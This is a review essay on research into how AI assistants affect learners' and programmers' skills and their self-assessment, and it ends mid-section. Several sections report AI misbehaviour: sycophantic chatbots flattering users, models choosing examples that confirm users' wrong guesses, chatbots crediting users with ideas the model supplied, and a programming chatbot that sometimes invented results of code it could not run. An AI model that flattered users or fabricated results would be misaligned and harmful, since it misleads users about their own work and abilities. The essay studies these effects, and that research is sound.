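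The plain chatbot may have harmed learning because it taught students wrong methods or because they copied its answers instead of working. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, supports the second explanation. When the researchers asked the plain chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51 percent of the time. Its errors lowered students' practice scores. But students did not do significantly worse on an exam problem when the chatbot had tended to use a wrong method on the matching practice problem. Arithmetic errors, which students should have been able to catch, lowered practice scores about as much as wrong methods did. Students also often began their chats by pasting in the problem or asking for the answer.

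That makes copying the likelier explanation, but the chatbot's errors may also have contributed. For problems that the chatbot always solved correctly, the paper's model estimates an exam loss of 3.5 points, which is not statistically significant. The model also implies that the plain chatbot raised practice scores on those problems by 36 points, about as much as the tutor did. A newer chatbot that rarely gets school maths wrong would therefore make practice look far more successful, but there is no reason to think students who copied from it would do any better on the exam.

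### What the students thought they had learned

After each exam, students rated how much they had learned in the session and how well they had done, from "Excellent" to "Very Poorly". Students who used the plain chatbot did not rate either significantly lower than students who used only books. Students who used the tutor rated their exam performance significantly higher than the books-only group, although they did no better. Both AI groups were also willing to give up more exam time for the AI's help than the books-only group was, by about 2 minutes for the plain chatbot and nearly 4 for the tutor.

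Bastani and colleagues call these perceptions overly optimistic. The students rated their own learning, and the researchers compared the ratings across groups. Nobody asked the students whether ChatGPT had caused them to learn less, so The Hechinger Report, an education news site, goes a little beyond the study when it writes that they did not think it had.

For the plain chatbot, the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. A loss of 5.4 points is small, and students rate themselves on a coarse scale, so even those who noticed the loss might have lowered their ratings only slightly. Students' earlier grades give a rough estimate of how much. In the paper's models, students whose grades predicted an exam score 5.4 points lower also rated their performance about 0.10 lower on the model's scale. The plain-chatbot group rated its performance 0.02 lower, with a margin of error of ±0.15. The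 survey therefore can't show whether these students missed the loss entirely or noticed it about as well as one would expect.

The scale's wording adds to the doubt. Its middle options were "Above Average", "Average" and "Below Average". Because everyone in a class had used the same tool, a student who had done about as well as their classmates could truthfully answer "Average" even if the whole class had learned less.

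Neither objection explains why the tutor group rated themselves higher. They may still have felt successful after practice, where they scored more than twice as high as students with books. Their ratings are therefore the better evidence of misjudgment in this experiment, even though the tutor did no measurable harm.

### Giving up after the AI disappears

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested only the first claim. They recruited 1,222 adults online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. Some people could consult GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar while they worked on a series of problems. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so people could get an answer just by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone.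 They could skip any problem, and mistakes carried no penalty.

| | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is probably inflated. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, to make sure participants could do basic fractions. People with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. The final sample included 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 in the other group, so more people who were weak at fractions remained in the AI group.

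In the second experiment, everyone first took a short test without AI, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, and removed it at the same point as the AI. With these controls, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained significant, while the difference in skipping, 10 percent against 7, was no longer significant. Both differences were significant in the reading experiment.

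Skipping could account for up to about half of the lost points in each experiment, if people would otherwise have solved the problems they skipped. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence that doesn't depend on ability. But people also skip problems because they can't solve them, and someone who had copied the previous 11 answers had practised less. A person who skips a problem because they can't solve it has judged their ability correctly.

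The AI users had missed practice that the others got, and they had just lost a tool that made the work effortless. The results don't show that AI destroyed a skill, since people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder, and that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of. The second idea is about self-knowledge, but the experiments compared people's performance, not how well they expected to perform. The AI users also skipped more problems, which doesn't suggest that they felt unusually capable.

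How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61 percent of those with access said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as people without access, and those who said they hadn't used it solved 89 percent. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who ignored it may have been more willing to make an effort.

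### Players who won with help and lost without it

In an experiment with the board game Othello, AI users rated themselves higher afterwards even though they had neither gained nor lost any measurable skill. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people play three endgames against a computer that always made its best move. The player with more of the 64 discs at the end wins. For the first endgame, 111 people could talk to a coach based on GPT-5.5, which had access to the best next move and would reveal it if asked. Another 100 people played all three endgames without the coach.

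Players with the coach finished the first endgame with 27.3 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for those without it. In the two endgames that everyone played alone, the groups differed by only a quarter of a disc, which was not significant. Yet the players who had used the coach then rated their success significantly higher, averaging 2.95 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.51 for the others.

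Ratings correlated with actual disc counts about equally in both groups (0.41 and 0.43). Former AI users could therefore tell good play from bad about as well as the others, but they rated similar results more generously. Perhaps their better first game had put them in a better mood, or a worse start had discouraged the others. Participants didn't estimate their disc counts, so we can't tell from the ratings which group judged itself more accurately.

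Among the 97 AI users who finished every endgame, those who did better with the coach tended to do worse without it (correlation −0.31). A player's assisted result was therefore a misleading guide to how they would compare with others when playing alone. The group as a whole played as well alone as people who had never had a coach, so the correlation isn't evidence that the coach made people worse.

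Differences in the chat logs may explain this. Players who asked for the best move more often did better in the assisted game but worse in the later ones. Explaining one's own thinking more often went with better results in the later games and no advantage in the assisted one. One player, whose first message was "where?!" and whose next four were all "now?", narrowly won the assisted endgame with 33 discs but averaged 24 alone. Another asked about general principles, such as whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones. This player lost the assisted endgame badly with 19 discs but averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study.

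Both players noticed the change. The first lowered their self-rating from 6 to 1, and the second raised theirs from 2 to 5. If the second player misjudged anything, it was the coach, which they described as unhelpful. Li and colleagues picked these cases because they were extreme, and they didn't assign players a way of talking to the coach. Players who already paid close attention to the board may have both explained themselves more and learned more because of that attention. Still, a lost game is hard to overlook, whereas a student who has copied a solution may not find out until the exam that they can't produce it themselves.

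### Eight days of looking things up

Most people who learn from a chatbot never take an exam on what they learned. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked people to spend at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning, half with ChatGPT and half with Google Search without its AI summaries. Participants wrote a daily diary entry about how they had looked for information and took a knowledge test at the end.

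The ChatGPT users scored 11.62 out of 17 on average and the Google users 12.86. The difference was not significant, and the reported *p*-value of 0.069 corresponds to a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.14. Only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT finished the study, compared with 21 of the 40 assigned to Google, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

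The groups differed more clearly on two individual questions. On one, about interpreting a nutrition label, 57 percent of the ChatGPT users and 95 percent of the Google users answered correctly, although the groups had been about equal on it before the study. On the other, which compared animal and plant protein, 21 percent of the ChatGPT users and 57 percent of the Google users were correct. But when researchers test many questions separately, some differences will look significant by chance.

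The diaries suggest how ChatGPT could have limited what people learned. ChatGPT users started with a narrow, personal question in 33 percent of entries, compared with 4 percent for Google users. They came away with a finished product, such as a meal plan or shopping list, in 47 percent of entries, compared with 6 percent for Google users. Someone who asks how much protein a person needs and receives a week of dinners has a useful answer, but may not be able to plan the next week alone.

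Mittal and colleagues warn of an "illusion of knowledge", a phrase they take from other researchers. Their experiment tested what people had learned but didn't compare it with how much people thought they had learned. The closest measure in the diaries is satisfaction, which people reported at the end of their search in 88 percent of the ChatGPT entries and 89 percent of the Google entries. Those who may have learned less were therefore about equally satisfied, but people can be satisfied with an answer without believing they have mastered the subject. Some ChatGPT users wrote that they felt less in control, and some began to doubt their ability to use the tool.

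### Months of use

A fifteen-minute experiment can't show what happens to professionals who use AI every day. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, describes a study of several medical centres that introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas. Before the centres used AI routinely, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent in colonoscopies they did without AI.

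A fall of 6 percentage points, about a fifth of the original rate, would matter to patients. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the fall could have other causes. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, particularly if doctors tended to use AI for the cases that worried them. Workloads or staff could also have changed. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may still have been able to recognise an adenoma but paid less attention when the AI was off. The system marked suspicious areas on a screen and did not generate text, so the result may not apply to chatbots. The detection rates also don't show whether the doctors noticed any change.

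Riva and colleagues also describe cases where people kept some benefit after long use. Customer-support workers resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average with an AI assistant, and kept part of this gain when the system went down. In a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved the drafts of junior lawyers more than those of senior ones. But on a later task without AI, mainly the senior lawyers benefited, and the juniors showed no gain on average. A junior who judged their progress by the assisted drafts would have overestimated it, though Riva and colleagues don't report whether any did.

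### When AI use improves learning

In Sierra Leone, an AI tutor appears to have helped students learn. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,763 students in 48 junior secondary maths classes. In the classes assigned to AI, teachers were asked to build half of the weekly lessons for eight weeks around Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, for a total of about 12 hours. Maths scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with the other classes, enough to move an average student ahead of about 60 percent of the comparison group. This gain is slightly larger than the loss of about 0.2 standard deviations from the plain chatbot in Turkey.

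Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The number of years is large partly because the typical yearly gain there is small, at an implied 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations or so. The estimate is also imprecise, since its *p*-value of 0.029 implies a plausible range from just above zero to nearly half a standard deviation. Google was testing its own product, although it registered the trial plan in advance.

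The trial still counts against any general claim that AI harms learning. Several differences from the Turkish experiment could explain its better result. Students used the AI for longer, and teachers led the lessons. According to Google, students sought to understand the material in over 90 percent of conversations, whereas many of the Turkish students with the plain chatbot asked for the answer. But the Turkish AI tutor also withheld answers, and it prevented the loss without producing a gain, so withholding answers may not be enough to improve learning.

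Ordinary chatbots can help people learn too. Riva and colleagues cite an experiment in which generative AI not designed for teaching raised undergraduates' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later. The gain was larger for students who had the AI explain concepts than for those who had it write for them. Researchers have found a similar pattern among programmers learning a new software library. Some researchers now design interfaces that make learners do the explaining.

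Whether people gain or lose skill by using an AI doesn't determine how accurately they assess themselves. Maria might learn a good deal about percentages by asking the chatbot to explain her mistake, but afterwards credit the chatbot with every calculation she gets right.

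## Programmers' beliefs about their speed, security and understanding with AI

Programming suits research on self-assessment because researchers can time a task, test the finished code and look up who added which lines to a project. They can compare the results with what programmers believe about how much time AI saves them, how secure their code is and how well they understand it. The evidence is strongest for speed and weakest for security.

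### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average.

Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did a simulated coin flip decide whether they could use AI for it, so they couldn't pick easier tasks for the AI. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers calculated

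change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted the result for differences in how hard the tasks were. A negative figure means that AI saved time.

| | Change in time | A task of 100 minutes without AI would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
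| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. Even if AI had lengthened tasks by only 2 percent, the developers' belief afterwards would have been off by 22 percentage points. The trial is therefore better evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect than that AI slowed them down by a fifth.

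The researchers calculated the slowdown from working times that the developers reported after each task, so the developers' own data contradicted their belief. The developers weren't poor judges of time in general, since their forecasts correlated fairly well with actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they did each task only once, so to judge how much time the AI had saved them, they had to imagine doing the same task without it.

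The programmers may also have mistaken easier work for faster work, although the trial didn't test this. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output or doing nothing visible.

The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, among developers who knew their projects extremely well. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned that better tools, or less familiar code, could produce a real speedup.

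Programmers can also underestimate how much AI speeds them up. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one, in which freelancers did a small, self-contained task with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. They finished 56 percent faster than people without it, but estimated their gain at only about 35 percent on average.

The two groups' beliefs were closer to each other than the measured effects were, which were a large time saving in one trial and a loss in the other. Moore and Healy's reasoning about quiz scores would predict this, because people with only a vague impression of the AI's effect should stay close to what they expected beforehand. METR's developers lowered their estimate of the time saved only from 24 to 20 percent over the trial. But two trials with such different tasks can't establish that explanation.

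### Newer tools and a trial that developers avoided

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, when many developers were already using coding agents, AI systems that plan a change, edit the files and run the tests themselves. In February, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (plausible range 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and 4 percent less for the 47 new developers (15 percent less to 9 percent more). The original group's estimate had gone from 19 percent longer to 18 percent shorter, though *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-driven programming, describes it as essentially unchanged.

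METR calls the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but describes its data as very weak evidence of how much more.

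The developers who expect AI to save them the most time are the least willing to work without it, so METR's experiment provides the least evidence about whether they are right. For the tasks that developers did submit, their forecasts seem to have been somewhat informative. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the outside analyst TFD (2026) estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

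Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between belief and measurement in ordinary programming work. In May 2026, METR (2026) knew of only one study that had collected survey answers and field-experiment results from the same people on the same measure, and that was its own trial from 2025. (The Copilot trial used a set exercise, not the participants' normal work.)

In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, the median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They gave lower estimates for the increase in the value of their work, with a median of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. Both answers can be accurate, since people may use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week without it.

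METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for a common overestimate, or overcorrected. The survey can't show which, because it didn't measure anyone's output and only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded. Its results fit a wider pattern described in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants. Studies find productivity gains most consistently when they rely on perceptions, and find more neutral and negative results when they use objective measures.

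### Seconds saved on simple tasks

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, tested similar beliefs on tasks where AI can save little time, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist or writing a short thank-you message. They ran three studies with 2,691 people in total. In the second, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take, and 1,001 people did them, alone or with a chatbot based on GPT-4o.

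| | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The measured time saving from using AI was not statistically significant. People predicted quite well how long they would take alone, but thought that using AI would take half as long as it did. They apparently forgot to count the time spent writing the prompt, which averaged 48.7 seconds, longer than they had expected the whole task to take. On the easier half of the tasks, using AI made people 10 seconds slower.

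AI reduced mental effort in this study, from 2.36 to 1.74 on a 7-point scale, though people didn't finish much sooner. A similar drop in effort could have misled METR's developers about their speed. But in the other two studies, where people chose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort.

Using the chatbot didn't correct the error. In the third study, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two more easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5 percent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that the tasks were quicker to do alone.

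The second study compared the average prediction in one sample with the average time in another, and the two samples only partly overlapped, so the results show how wrong the predictions were on average but not how wrong any one person was. The AI group also had to send at least one prompt, even for sums they could do in their heads. Times might be closer to the predictions with an assistant that needs no typed prompt.

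### Less secure code, more trust in it

A program with a security hole usually runs as well as one without it, so programmers can't tell whether their code is safe by running it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Neil Perry and colleagues (2023) tested whether an assistant makes this judgment harder. They gave 47 people programming tasks related to security and let some of them use an assistant based on Codex, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

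Participants who trusted the assistant less and worked harder on their prompts wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities. People who knew more about security may have been warier to begin with, so this doesn't show that distrust made their code safer.

Codex is far weaker than current models, so the finding about the code may be out of date. The finding about trust could still hold, since a better model can write safer code without making its users better at spotting the unsafe parts. Researchers could settle this by measuring vulnerabilities and programmers' beliefs about security, with and without a current tool. Such evidence is scarce, and the closest newer findings concern errors in general rather than security flaws in particular.

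*Vibe Coding* describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers still showed productivity gains, but bugs per developer and incidents per proposed code change had grown several times faster than those gains. The data don't come from a randomised comparison, don't separate security flaws from other faults, and don't show whether developers thought their code was sound.

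Some programmers may trust code because they are wrong about what the assistant has done. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), O'Brien, Alves and colleagues searched 11,429 conversations about Python programming with a chatbot that could only read and write text. In 450 of them, users wrote as if the chatbot could do more, such as open a web page, run code or remember an earlier session. It explicitly refused in only a minority of these, and in some it invented a result.

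Someone who wrongly thinks the chatbot has run the code has a false reason to trust that code. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and many assistants can now run code, so this belief is now more often true. O'Brien and colleagues also cite research in which beginners assumed that AI-written code was correct even after hearing that it might contain bugs.

### Learning a library with an assistant

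A programmer can deliver correct, secure code without understanding it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this in an experiment run through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

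The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about 15 percentage points. This fits the chart in Anthropic's summary (about 50 percent against 65) better than the 17 percent stated in the text of both the summary and the paper. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them themselves. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not significant.

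Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked. The table covers the 24 people who fell into one of six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
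| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who asked for explanations did at least as well as the group without AI, even when the AI had written their code. But the groups were tiny, and the score of 86 percent comes from only two people. Participants also chose how to work, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

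AI users rated their own learning lower than the group without AI did, and some wrote that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. However, they answered these questions after the quiz had exposed those gaps, and programmers at work have no such quiz. The two groups found the quiz about equally hard, although the AI users did much worse. This suggests that AI users may not have realised how badly they had done, but nobody estimated their own score.

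### Novices with working programs

Beginners show a wider gap between what they hand in and what they remember of it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 students early in a computer science degree half an hour to write three short programs. They could use either ChatGPT or Google Search with its AI features turned off.

| | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
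| Score for the programs | 89% | 69% |
| Quiz about the tasks, straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Same quiz, 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Recalled a line of their own code accurately, straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| Share of the code they called their own | 45% | 81% |

The two groups forgot at about the same rate, so the difference must have arisen during the work. ChatGPT users spent an average of 16 minutes on it, compared with 24 for the others, and may have remembered less partly because they had seen less of the code. The students didn't predict their quiz scores, so the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT users overestimated their knowledge.

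The students' lower sense of ownership doesn't look like an error either. Of the 29 ChatGPT users, 15 pasted in the task and accepted the answer, while 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT to check it. If the first group had claimed almost none of the code and the second almost all of it, the average would have been close to the 45 percent that students reported. Stanković and colleagues made the same objection to *Your Brain on ChatGPT*.

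### When an agent writes nearly all the code

A user can produce a whole application with a coding agent without typing any of the code. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a course in which 18 pairs of Brazilian students had a week to build an application with agents. The 33 students who answered a survey credited themselves with a median of 50 percent of the ideas and 20 percent of the code. Only 27 percent agreed that the code was truly theirs, but 52 percent said it reflected their own ideas, and the same share would show the project in their portfolio. One student compared themselves to an engineer and the AI to a bricklayer.

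Most of these students knew that they didn't understand their programs. The median student had read 30 percent of the generated code before saving it to the project. When asked whether they could explain any part of the code to a colleague, 58 percent said no, and 55 percent said that they couldn't change it without the agent. The assignment may have made this worse. It asked for 100,000 lines of code, and several students blamed that target for their lack of review.

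The students' accounts of who had done the work were less reliable. The course required them to declare, with each saved set of changes, whether an agent had written it and whether they had edited it by hand. For 15 students, Pinto and colleagues could compare these declarations with the share of the code that the student claimed, and found almost no correlation (0.02). Eleven of the 15 had never declared any work by hand, yet they claimed a median of 20 percent of the code.

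Some students may have taken credit for the AI's work, while others may have forgotten to declare their edits. Others seem to have counted planning as coding. One student claimed 55 percent of the code because the ideas and structure had existed before the agent started. The source of the ideas is also hard to trace, since agents submitted 69 percent of the written specifications, which state what a program should do. A student could have dictated a specification in detail or asked for it in four words, and the record often doesn't show which.

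Simply operating the agent seems to strengthen the feeling of ownership. In 10 of 14 pairs, the student who had submitted more changes felt more ownership of the code than their partner, but these students did not report knowing the code significantly better. The difference in ownership only just reached statistical significance, and Pinto and colleagues ran many such tests without correcting for their number.

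There is less evidence from outside the classroom. In *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026), Seo, Deldari and Mentis studied 30 participants. The more the AI had contributed, the less participants felt that the code was theirs, but they remained about as willing to take responsibility for it once it was in use.

Some well-known developers take the same position. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), Armin Ronacher treats every line as his own responsibility, whoever wrote it, and Mitchell Hashimoto insists on thoroughly reviewing AI-written code by hand before releasing it. But the study also includes the quotation "These days I don't read much code anymore." In a 2024 survey about IBM's coding assistant, *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant*, one respondent accepted responsibility for knowing what went into the code, while another wanted the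 tool to take full responsibility for not reproducing copyrighted material.

Programmers who feel responsible for their code may still be unable to repair it themselves. Of the 17 students in Pinto and colleagues' survey who felt responsible for defects in their code, six said they couldn't modify it without the agent.

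## How the assistant's praise and design change users' self-assessment

Chatbots comment on their users' writing as well as supplying text. When Maria pastes in her paragraph on the hardship fund, the chatbot may call the idea insightful before suggesting any changes. If she takes the compliment as evidence, she will think better of her own work. Whether she should depends on how freely the chatbot gives compliments. Designers can also change what users must do to get an answer, for instance by making Maria attempt the paragraph first. Some have tested whether this helps people learn, but few have tested whether it helps them judge their own ability.

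### What praise is worth as evidence

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it agrees with users or flatters them whether or not they deserve it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) attributes this partly to training, in which companies adjust models according to people's ratings of their answers, and people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

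Praise is informative only if good work attracts more of it than bad work. By the rules of probability,

odds that the work is good, after praise = odds before × P(praise | good work) / P(praise | bad work)

Suppose Maria thinks her paragraph has a 50 percent chance of being good. A strict colleague praises 80 percent of good paragraphs and 20 percent of bad ones, so the colleague's praise should raise her estimate to 80 percent. A chatbot praises 95 percent of both, so its praise should leave her estimate at 50 percent. If she treats the chatbot's praise like the colleague's, she will overestimate the chance that her paragraph is good.

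Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found signs of this mistake in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, with 1,083 people, three groups briefly discussed gun control with GPT-4o, and a control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The researchers told the chatbot to validate the first group's views and question the second's, and gave it no instructions for the third. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and other political topics, and the third, with 1,183, also used Claude and Gemini.

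Short chats about gun control with sycophantic chatbots raised people's ratings of themselves relative to the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Such a chat can't have made anyone more intelligent, so the rise was unwarranted. People also considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, which may be why they didn't discount the sycophantic chatbots' agreement. But the higher self-ratings don't show that flattered users would expect to score higher on a test, with or without AI.

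The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts from those of validation. The facts mainly drove the changes in people's political attitudes, and the validation drove their enjoyment. This doesn't show which of the two raised people's opinion of themselves.

The effect may not last, or may depend on the topic. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and others had no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 0.06 standard deviations higher relative to the average person and 0.11 higher relative to people they knew. Neither difference was statistically significant. A small effect could still exist, but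 three weeks of affirmation didn't greatly change how people rated themselves.

*Tailored to you* (2026) also found no change in people's general belief in their own abilities after five sessions with a personalised chatbot, though personalised advice does not necessarily include praise.

Much of the other research on sycophancy concerns opinions and decisions, and its results are mixed. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) reports that one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. In an experiment with 1,500 people, according to an abstract quoted by Human Progress, AI advice moved choices away from people's initial leanings on average, even though the model flattered them and favoured arguments for their side.

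A chatbot can also affect users' self-confidence without praising them, just by sounding sure. Koch describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed. Those who worked with a confident AI stayed more confident after they stopped working with it. Real-time feedback reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

### True examples that confirm a wrong guess

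A chatbot can mislead people about how well they are doing even if everything it tells them is true. Batista and Griffiths tested this by giving 557 people a modified version of a classic puzzle, in which they saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them. GPT-5.1 then gave them two more sequences, one at a time, and after each they guessed again and rated how likely they were to be right. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that rise by two.

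If the numbers go no higher than 20, there are 1,000 sequences of three even numbers, and only 8 of them rise by two. If the chatbot picked at random from the sequences the rule allows, the chance of seeing 8-10-12 would be 1 in 8 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the true one. Someone who saw it should then become much surer of the narrow rule. But a chatbot that picks examples to fit the person's guess would show 8-10-12 under either rule, so the example is no evidence for one over the other.

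Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that people who don't know how a chatbot picks its examples can reason flawlessly and still become more confident in a wrong guess. In their experiment, they varied how the chatbot chose its example sequences and measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
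| Contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Run the game, with no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to make people feel intelligent and correct, and 11.8 percent of them found the rule. The harm in this task therefore seems to have come more from the choice of examples than from compliments. Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 did about as badly as when it was told to confirm people's guesses.

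In the random group, 16.1 percent of participants left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent in the confirming group, which makes the comparison of confidence less reliable. Participants also rated their confidence in only a single answer. Someone who was wrongly sure of the rule had misjudged how well they did with the chatbot, but may have had a modest opinion of their ability to solve such puzzles.

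### Credit for the model's idea

Praise could distort self-assessment more directly if a chatbot credited its users with ideas that it had supplied. Tuor's essay *Dead Cognitions* (2026) calls this "attribution laundering". A user types a half-formed thought, and the model works out an argument but introduces it with a phrase such as "building on your insight". Tuor argues that training favours such phrases because raters prefer replies that find an important point in a muddled question over replies that tell the user they have confused two issues. Users would then find it increasingly hard to tell which thoughts were theirs. Tuor offers no experiment to support this.

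*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 percent of their messages, often by rephrasing and extending something the user had said. One praised "the architectural shift you've just articulated" as potentially worth billions. The study looked at conversations in which users had developed delusions, so the share in ordinary conversations may be far lower. The logs also don't show whether users came to see the chatbot's additions as their own ideas.

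No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of a chatbot crediting users with its idea. Rathje and colleagues varied whether the chatbot agreed with people. Zindulka and colleagues tested memory for the source of ideas, but didn't vary what the chatbot said about that source. A researcher could combine the two by giving everyone the same idea, calling it the user's insight in one group and the chatbot's suggestion in the other, and asking a week later whose it was. The compliment might have little effect on people who write the idea up themselves, since Zindulka and colleagues' participants already claimed most such ideas without encouragement.

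### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

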